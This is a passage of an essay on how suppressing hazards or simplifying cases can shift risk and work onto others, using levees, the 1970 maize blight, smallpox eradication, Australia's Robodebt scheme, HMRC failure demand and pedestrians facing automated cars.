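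Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, used property records from eight American cities to compare homes that gained a levee with homes outside the floodplain, before and after construction. He found that levees were associated with an increase in the value of housing at risk. He also pointed out that once officials accredit a levee, owners behind it no longer have to buy flood insurance. A flood that gets past the levee may therefore reach more property and leave its owners with less money to rebuild.

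*Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025), a working paper on the 1936 Flood Control Act, comes closest to a null result. The Act led to embankments and floodwalls that protected about 5 per cent of American land. Ouazad and Kahn used census data from 1940 onwards to compare neighbourhoods on either side of the boundaries of protected areas. House prices rose on the protected side relative to the other, but population density rose in some versions of the analysis and fell in others. Higher prices don't necessarily mean higher flood losses, because house prices include the land, which usually survives a flood.

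Ouazad and Kahn also simulated a government that can't commit to a long-term plan. It builds a larger levee system than a government that can, and three to four times as many people move into the floodplain. In the simulation, a government that can commit builds levees but lets them gradually decay, so fewer people move in expecting protection to continue. This plan might be hard to carry out, since residents would ask each later government for repairs.

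A levee can reduce total damage and still leave some people worse off. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study of a levee district on the Mississippi, where levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk of damage for about a third of the homes behind them. A levee that keeps out moderate floods can hold water in when a bigger flood overtops it.

Zoning rules can also draw people towards a hazard. PreventionWeb's *Flood-risk classifications can drive risky development* reports an analysis of more than 2,300 American counties, in which 24 per cent of development was within 250 metres of officially mapped high-risk zones. Building just outside a zone is cheaper because the rules don't apply there, but floods can still reach those buildings. Some of this clustering would occur without any map, because many towns grew up beside rivers.

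### The maize blight of 1970

Seed companies produce hybrid maize by crossing two inbred lines. The plants that bear the seed must not pollinate themselves, so workers used to pull off their pollen-bearing tassels by hand. From the early 1960s, companies avoided this work by using Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which prevents a plant from producing working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a maize plant inherits it from its mother. Hybrids with very different nuclear genes could therefore share the same cytoplasm.

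The cytoplasm also made plants vulnerable to race T, a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* links one gene, T-urf13, to both the sterility that saved the companies labour and the sensitivity to the fungus's toxin. By 1970, an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of American maize had Texas cytoplasm, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*. Race T spread through the south-eastern states from late February and had reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August.

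In July 1970, forecasters expected a corn harvest of 4.8 billion bushels. The actual harvest was about 700 million bushels smaller, a shortfall of roughly 15 per cent. Pataky (2020) puts the average yield 16 per cent below the previous year's, largely because of race T, and Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the cost at $1 billion. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* gives a loss of 25 per cent of the national crop, which doesn't fit the harvest figures.

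Drought may explain part of the shortfall. Bauer reports severe drought in some areas, including the western Corn Belt, whereas *Blight is right* (2012) argues that the weather of 1970 was fine compared with the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993. *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compared each county's yield with the yield predicted from its records for other years. Yields were far below expectation in the south-east, where the blight was severe, but stable or higher in the north and west. If drought had been the main cause, the western counties should have done worst.

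Field trials also show the role of the cytoplasm. Before the epidemic, researchers in Wisconsin studied a different disease, yellow leaf blight, by planting inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), the plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant.

The industry recovered quickly. Pathologists had identified the cause and a possible remedy by late summer 1970, and growers went back to seed with normal cytoplasm. Pataky reports that within two years the average yield was 10 per cent above any previous record. The early recovery owed much to luck. Yields were already at a record in 1971, when much of the crop still had Texas cytoplasm. Bauer considered the weather the most important reason. An early spring let the maize mature before the blight took hold, and a cool, dry spell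 from mid-July slowed the fungus. Even so, about 55 per cent of the acreage in the Corn Belt had slight or mild infection.

Critics of the seed industry treated the blight as proof that the industry had bred dangerously uniform crops. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* quotes the activist Pat Mooney's complaint that the many brand names had hidden how similar the seeds were. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues instead that the epidemic was an unlucky and unusual consequence of a useful technology, not a grievous error. Even if luck explains why a strain so well suited to this cytoplasm appeared when it did, it doesn't explain why one strain could damage so much of the crop.

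There had also been warnings. Bruns notes that researchers found the mutation in the Philippines in 1961, and Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, warned about the shared cytoplasm in the spring of 1970. *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens* describes a similar outbreak in South Africa in 1974, after which breeders there withdrew Texas cytoplasm. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* describes a parallel case in oats, where breeders introduced a gene that made the plants susceptible to another fungus, which causes Victoria blight.

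The maize blight is a poor example of Holling and Meffe's causal chain, because the disease had been a minor problem in the United States before 1969 and nobody had been suppressing small outbreaks. Seed companies wanted to avoid detasseling, and the maize they adopted to do so lacked the differences between plants that would have limited the damage.

A formula for the variability of a harvest shows why the number of hybrids gave no protection. Suppose a country divides its land equally among N varieties, each yield has a standard deviation of σ, and each pair of yields has a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the average yield is

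σ × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ).

With ten varieties that vary independently (ρ = 0), this is 0.32σ. With ρ = 0.5 it is 0.74σ, and with ρ = 1 it is σ, the same as for a single variety. At ρ = 0.5, going from ten varieties to a hundred lowers it only to 0.71σ. The yields of the 1970 hybrids may have been fairly independent when the threat was an insect or a dry week, but against race T their correlation was close to 1. A farmer who bought three brands to spread the risk could have bought three hybrids with the same weakness.

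Growing different crops reduces the correlation further, but it has drawbacks. Researchers in the Upper Midwest spent three years comparing an ordinary rotation of maize and soybeans with a five-crop rotation. The ordinary rotation yielded 8 to 12 per cent more maize in the first two years and 5 per cent less in the third. The five-crop system also had a pest outbreak in its soybeans and slugs in its canola. By the third year the two systems earned about the same overall, because the five-crop system cost less to run. Three years is too short a time to tell whether the five-crop system would have steadier harvests over decades.

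### Smallpox

Suppressing a disturbance does not always make a later one worse, as the eradication of smallpox shows. The disease killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, until vaccinators traced and broke the last chains of infection. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The only later cases came from a laboratory-linked outbreak in Birmingham, England, in 1978, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

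The disease could be eradicated because the virus had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to find, and people who recovered did not remain carriers. Once the last patient stopped being infectious, there was no source from which a natural epidemic could restart. The virus could not build up without a host, whereas fuel in a forest builds up when there are no fires.

People's vulnerability did increase, however. Countries stopped routine vaccination, partly because the vaccine occasionally caused serious harm, and most people born since then have no immunity. If vaccination had stopped while there were still ten smallpox cases a year, the unvaccinated would have been much like unburned fuel. Stopping was safe only because cases had reached zero, and it remains safe only as long as nobody releases the virus from a laboratory or recreates it.

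The smallpox vaccine also protected people against related viruses, including mpox (formerly monkeypox), so ending vaccination can let those viruses spread further. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a related virus spreads from each patient to an average of 1.1 others when nobody has protection, and the vaccine prevents 85 per cent of infections. If 80 per cent of people are vaccinated, each patient infects an average of 1.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.85) ≈ 0.35 others. One case caught from an animal then leads to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 1.5 cases in total, including the first. If only 20 per cent are vaccinated, each patient infects 0.91 others and the average total is about 11. If nobody is vaccinated, the virus can keep spreading indefinitely.

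Mpox has become more common since smallpox vaccination ended, and in 2022 it spread to many countries that had rarely seen it. Falling immunity is a likely reason but not the only one. Doctors have become better at detecting mpox, people may have had more contact with infected animals, and the 2022 outbreak spread mainly through sexual contact, which can carry a virus quickly through a network of partners. Even if falling immunity caused all the extra mpox, the harm would be small compared with the benefit of ending smallpox.

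### What separates the cases

Four conditions largely determine whether suppression leads to a worse disaster.

| | Does the hazard build up? | Does exposure grow? | Do all units share a weakness? | Is removal complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | Yes, where fuel accumulates | Yes, if people build in forests | Partly, where fuel is continuous | No |
| Floods | No | Often | Yes, behind the same levee | No |
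| Maize blight | No | Yes, as Texas cytoplasm spread | Yes | No |
| Smallpox | No | Yes, as immunity fell | Yes, no immunity | Yes, outside laboratories |

The conditions combine by multiplication. Let n be the number of breaches a year, h the strength of the hazard when it gets through, x the amount of property or life exposed, and s the share of it that fails at once. The expected loss is then roughly

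n × h × x × s

a year. Suppression reduces n, but it can increase the other three. Suppose it cuts breaches from one every ten years to one every hundred, while h, x and s each double. A breach will then do eight times as much damage as before, but the expected loss will be 20 per cent lower. If x triples instead of doubling, a breach will do twelve times as much damage and the expected loss will be 20 per cent higher. Complete removal makes n zero, so growth in the other three no longer matters, although a removal that only looks complete is dangerous because people stop preparing.

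The formula treats a loss of twelve million every century as equivalent to one of 1.2 million every decade. A town may be able to rebuild after the smaller loss but not the larger one. To avoid the larger loss, it might reasonably pay for a levee that slightly raises its average costs, or refuse one that lowers them.

A road reserved for automated vehicles resembles the levee and the maize more than the forest. Keeping cyclists off the road for ten years need not increase the hazard the way suppressing fires lets fuel build up, though the people who take over in an emergency may lose their skills. Exposure grows if employers and hospitals come to depend on the road. If every vehicle runs the same software, they all share its weaknesses, and buying from five manufacturers would help little if all five used the same map. Cyclists also can't be kept out completely, since a gate can fail and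 a cyclist can climb a fence.

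## Who deals with the variety that is removed?

A cyclist who can no longer use a road reserved for automated vehicles still has to get to work. She may take a longer route, share a busier road with lorries, or buy a car. Reserving the road leaves its operator with fewer situations to handle and the cyclist with more.

Variety reduction can also remove work altogether, as when a benefits office stops requiring renewals when nothing has changed. Many schemes remove some work and move some to other people. If standard pallets save a warehouse ten minutes a lorry but add four minutes to the supplier's packing, they remove six minutes of work and move four to the supplier, though the warehouse would record a saving of ten.

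### Simplifying the description

An office can also cut the variety that reaches it by recording less about each case. The caretaker of a block of twenty flats might replace twenty thermometer readings with their average. He then has only one number to watch, but the cold flats are as cold as before and he can't tell which ones they are. Beer's term "attenuation" covers both averaging the readings and screwing a window shut, though only the second removes a disturbance. Scott's foresters did both, first simplifying their records and then the forest.

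A shorter description is harmless if every case it merges needs the same response. A postal worker who reads only the postcode can ignore the names, because letters with the same postcode go into the same bag. If the merged cases need different responses, some will get the wrong one, and the records won't show which ones did.

### Robodebt

The Australian government ran a scheme of this kind, known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, because the law based each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's income. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the yearly figures that employers gave the tax office. According to a later royal commission (a public inquiry), whose overview is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department asked people to explain any difference online. If someone didn't reply,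 or just confirmed the employer's figure, the department's software divided that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.

An invented example shows how this creates a false debt. A benefit pays 500 a fortnight and falls by half of any income above 100. Someone earns 1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights without claiming, then loses the job and claims for 13 fortnights with no income. The correct payment is 13 × 500 = 6,500. But the year's earnings of 15,600 come to 600 a fortnight when spread over 26. At that income the benefit would be

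500 − (600 − 100) / 2 = 250.

The office concludes that it should have paid 13 × 250 = 3,250, and demands the other 3,250 back. Under Robodebt, it could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which here would be 325.

Averaging sometimes gives the right answer. Suppose the person claims all year, earning 300 in half of the fortnights and 900 in the other half. The correct payments are 400 and 100, which average 250, the same as the payment for the average income of 600. This works because the benefit falls in a straight line between incomes of 100 and 1,100, and because the claim covers the whole year. Errors can arise when income moves outside that range or when the person earns some of it while not claiming.

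The yearly total leaves out most of the information needed to tell these cases apart. Even if an office records each fortnight only as worked or not worked, a year has 2²⁶ possible patterns, or about 67 million (26 bits). If the wage is always the same, the total has only 27 possible values (4.8 bits). More than ten million patterns have exactly 13 working fortnights, and all produce the same average.

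Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed official data for the royal commission and summarised the results on Austaxpolicy. Among young people on benefits who had any income, fewer than 3 per cent had a stable income through the year. The share was about 5 per cent for people on the main unemployment payment and between 5 and 10 per cent for those on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. Averaging therefore gave the wrong fortnightly income for nearly everyone with earnings, but not every debt was false, since the department had overpaid some of these people.

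The department had used the same comparison for years with much less trouble. Each year, officers picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies, checked each one, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give more exact figures. A yearly total is good enough for choosing which files to investigate, but under Robodebt the department treated it as proof of a debt.

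The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At 20,000 a year, officers would have needed 43 years to check them. The department could have hired more officers or kept checking only the largest discrepancies, but it gave the checking to the recipients instead. They had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

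In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, partly because it was writing to old addresses. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online version.

Some of the work came back to the department. The online system failed so badly that the department had to take on many temporary staff to answer enquiries. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages in the others. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when the Federal Court was about to declare that they could not establish a debt.

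The government had expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. It ended up cancelling $1.751 billion in debts and refunding $746 million to about 381,000 people who had already paid. The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

A Senate committee, in *Accountability and justice*, counted about 433,000 people with unlawful debts, while Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, puts the number of people affected by the scheme at about 450,000. The often-quoted cost of $2.4 billion is mostly cancelled and refunded debts, according to the breakdown in The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. Compensation for the harm is $587 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government paid about $112 million of this in 2022, and the Federal Court approved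 the other $475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people registered for the second sum, an average of $3,800 each. The law firm administering it expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Two mothers whose sons died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices took part in the case.

Bad arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the scheme lasted four years. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that one official intentionally misled another department in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for the cabinet, and that a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared four others. It did not refer either of the two for prosecution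 because it lacked enough admissible evidence. If they had answered honestly, the government might have ended the scheme in its first year of full operation. The simplified records also made the deception easier to sustain, because a file containing only an average gave no sign that the debt was wrong.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would increase the government's capacity to handle varied cases. These included more social workers, more face-to-face help and proper consultation with front-line staff, who can notice when a case doesn't fit the rule. The commission also recommended that the government publish the rules its decision-making software follows, so that independent experts can check them.

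### The second phone call

Standard services usually move work in less dramatic ways. For example, a form has no box for someone with two part-time jobs, so she guesses, gets the wrong bill and rings up about it. The management consultant John Seddon called such contacts "failure demand", demand that arises because an organisation failed to do something or failed to do it right. According to the NHS's Strategy Unit, he got the idea from telesales teams in the computer industry, which were struggling with repeat calls from customers whose problems they hadn't solved.

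An office that counts only its own time can mistake failure demand for efficiency. Suppose an adviser can settle a case in one 20-minute conversation, or follow an 8-minute script that leads to another call half the time. If every call has the same chance of failing, a case takes an average of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 scripted calls. Suppose also that callers queue for 12 minutes before each call.

| | Adviser's time per case | Caller's time per case |
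|---|---|---|
| One full conversation | 20 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Scripted calls | 16 minutes | 40 minutes |

The script saves the office four minutes per case but adds eight minutes for the caller. If more than 60 per cent of calls led to another, each case would need more than two and a half calls on average, and the office would also spend more time per case than it would without the script.

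Seddon's estimates of failure demand are high. AmCham Australia's *Failure Demand*, a promotional article that uses his definition, gives 20 to 60 per cent of customer demand in financial services and up to 80 per cent in utilities. Open University's *Is some demand unnecessary?* also gives up to 80 per cent for calls to service centres, but it takes the concept from Seddon, and its figure may not come from a separate measurement. People who sell ways to reduce failure demand have a reason to find a lot of it, and may be more likely to study organisations that are already in trouble.

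Better evidence comes from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) reports HMRC's own estimate that 72 per cent of the calls it received in 2023–24 were failure demand. An organisation has little reason to exaggerate its failures, but HMRC was trying to move people from the telephone to its website, and a large share of avoidable calls would support that plan.

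The 72 per cent also includes calls caused by delays, which can happen even when the standard service fits the case, so it is an upper limit on the share of calls that came from people whose circumstances didn't fit. More online services would not necessarily remove those calls. The National Audit Office's *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service* points out that digital services are better suited to straightforward queries, so people with complicated affairs may still need to ring.

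HMRC's figures also show how much work had moved to the callers. In 2022–23, customers and their agents spent 7 million hours waiting to speak to an adviser, up from 3.2 million three years earlier. Advisers spent 4.7 million hours answering and handling calls in 2022–23, so callers waited about an hour and a half for each hour of an adviser's work. Over those three years, advisers' hours fell by 6 per cent and the average call became 21 per cent longer, which implies that they answered about 22 per cent fewer calls (0.94 / 1.21 = 0.78).

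Simpler tax rules could reduce the work for both taxpayers and HMRC. Tax Adviser's *HMRC need to break vicious cycle of ‘failure demand’* (2025) reports an Audit Office estimate that the tax system costs British businesses £15.4 billion a year, and a professional body's view that simplification could lower everyone's costs. If Parliament merges two allowances, taxpayers no longer have to work out which one applies, and HMRC no longer has to correct their mistakes. But somebody still has to tell the allowances apart if HMRC only merges the two boxes on its form.

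### How walkers lost the roadway

Changing the world can also move work, as the history of American streets shows. In *Street Rivals* (2007), the historian Peter Norton describes how people in the early twentieth century walked, played and sold goods in the roadway, and saw motorists as intruders. As traffic deaths rose, many newspapers and parents blamed drivers. In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour.

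Such a device would have reduced the variety of things a car could do, so that pedestrians had less to cope with. Motor clubs, dealers and manufacturers campaigned against it, and Cincinnati's voters rejected it. The industry then promoted restrictions on pedestrians instead. It popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", slang for an ignorant country person, to ridicule people who crossed where they liked. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted rules that confined pedestrians largely to marked crossings, and these became a model for other cities.

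The rules removed some work, since a driver halfway along a block had fewer people to watch for and a pedestrian at a crossing had fewer directions to look in. But walkers had to make detours and wait, and parents had to find somewhere else for their children to play. Norton's evidence from newspapers and trade publications shows that the motor industry worked hard for this outcome. It can't show how different the streets would have been without the campaign, because traffic was growing anyway and the police had their own reasons to want order. The Cincinnati petition shows that people at the time saw more than one way to simplify the street, and that the choice determined who would have to adapt.

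### When the car always stops

Automated cars could reverse this history. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Adam Millard-Ball (2018) modelled a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both want to avoid a collision. Pedestrians usually hesitate in front of a human driver because the driver may be drunk, distracted or impatient. With an automated car that always yields, pedestrians can step out whenever they like.

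The walker's decision can be written as an inequality. Let b be the benefit of crossing at once, c the harm from a collision and p the chance that the car won't stop. Stepping out is worthwhile if (1 − p)b > pc, or

p < b / (b + c).

Suppose a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a short wait. The walker should then step out only if the chance that the car won't stop is below about 1 in 10,000. If a human driver fails to stop 1 time in 1,000 and an automated car 1 time in 100,000, the walker will wait for the human driver and step out in front of the automated car.

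If enough people did this, automated cars would crawl through busy streets. Millard-Ball thought some passengers might go back to driving themselves. Cities might also put up fences and punish jaywalking more strictly, or let pedestrians have the streets. Fences would move the work back to pedestrians. The pressure to build them would be greatest after a ban on human drivers, because people would have learned not to fear any of the remaining cars.

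Early field evidence did not show people taking advantage of such cars. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume, so that the car seemed to drive itself, and studied 67 people who met it at a crossing or a roundabout. They generally dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved forward just as they were about to cross. But these people were seeing such a car for the first time, while the pedestrians Millard-Ball describes take advantage of the car because they have learned from experience that it will stop.

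In San Francisco in 2023, protesters found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and in 2024 men stood in front of a Waymo car to harass the woman inside. These incidents show that people will exploit a machine that won't push past them. But we can learn little from them about everyday crossing, because most pedestrians want to cross the road rather than stop the car.

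Waymo's low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians also doesn't show whether people step out more often in front of automated cars. Injuries would be rare if people behaved as usual, but also if they stepped out more often and the cars always stopped. A better test would count how often people step out in front of automated and human-driven cars at the same crossings, and repeat the count over several years.

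The effect may also be small while most cars still have human drivers. With the invented numbers above, if a walker can't tell the two kinds of car apart, the average risk stays above 1 in 10,000 until about 91 per cent of the cars are automated. Waymo's roof sensors make its cars easy to recognise, which could bring the effect sooner, but a walker who trusts a Waymo still has to watch for human drivers in the next lane. Companies could also program their cars to yield less readily, which would restore some of the walker's doubt by making the cars more dangerous.

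### When it is fair to move the work

Moving work to someone else is efficient if they can do it at lower cost. A supplier who is already packing boxes can put them on a standard pallet more easily than a warehouse can repack them. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly favoured placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply.

Robodebt did the reverse. The department had legal powers to demand wage records from employers, but it left former employees to get them, and they could only ask. Employers would have been a better choice because their payroll software already holds the figures. In 2018 Australia began requiring employers to report wages to the tax office each time they paid their staff. This adds to employers' duties, but software can do most of the reporting, and the reports show when an employer paid the money.

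People may agree to do work even when they are badly placed to do it. Buyers of flat-pack furniture assemble it more slowly than a factory could, but in return they pay less and can fit the box in their car. The arrangement is fair because they know in advance that they will have to assemble the furniture, and they can buy it assembled elsewhere. A person on benefits has no other welfare department to apply to, so filling in the department's form is poor evidence that they consent to the work.

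Payment can make up for a lack of choice, but the total gain has to be large enough to cover the payment. Suppose a roadside fence saves 10,000 people in vehicles six seconds each per day, or 1,000 minutes. If 300 walkers each make a three-minute detour, they lose 900 minutes. The fence is efficient by this measure because it saves 100 minutes overall, but the walkers get none of the benefit. The calculation also excludes people who give up the trip, and it counts a minute in a warm car the same as a minute on foot in the rain.

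The road's operator could compensate the walkers by paying for a footbridge that cuts the detour to one minute. The walkers would then lose 300 minutes a day instead of 900, and the operator would bear part of the burden of its own simplification. But if the bridge had only steps, anyone using a wheelchair would still have to take the three-minute detour.
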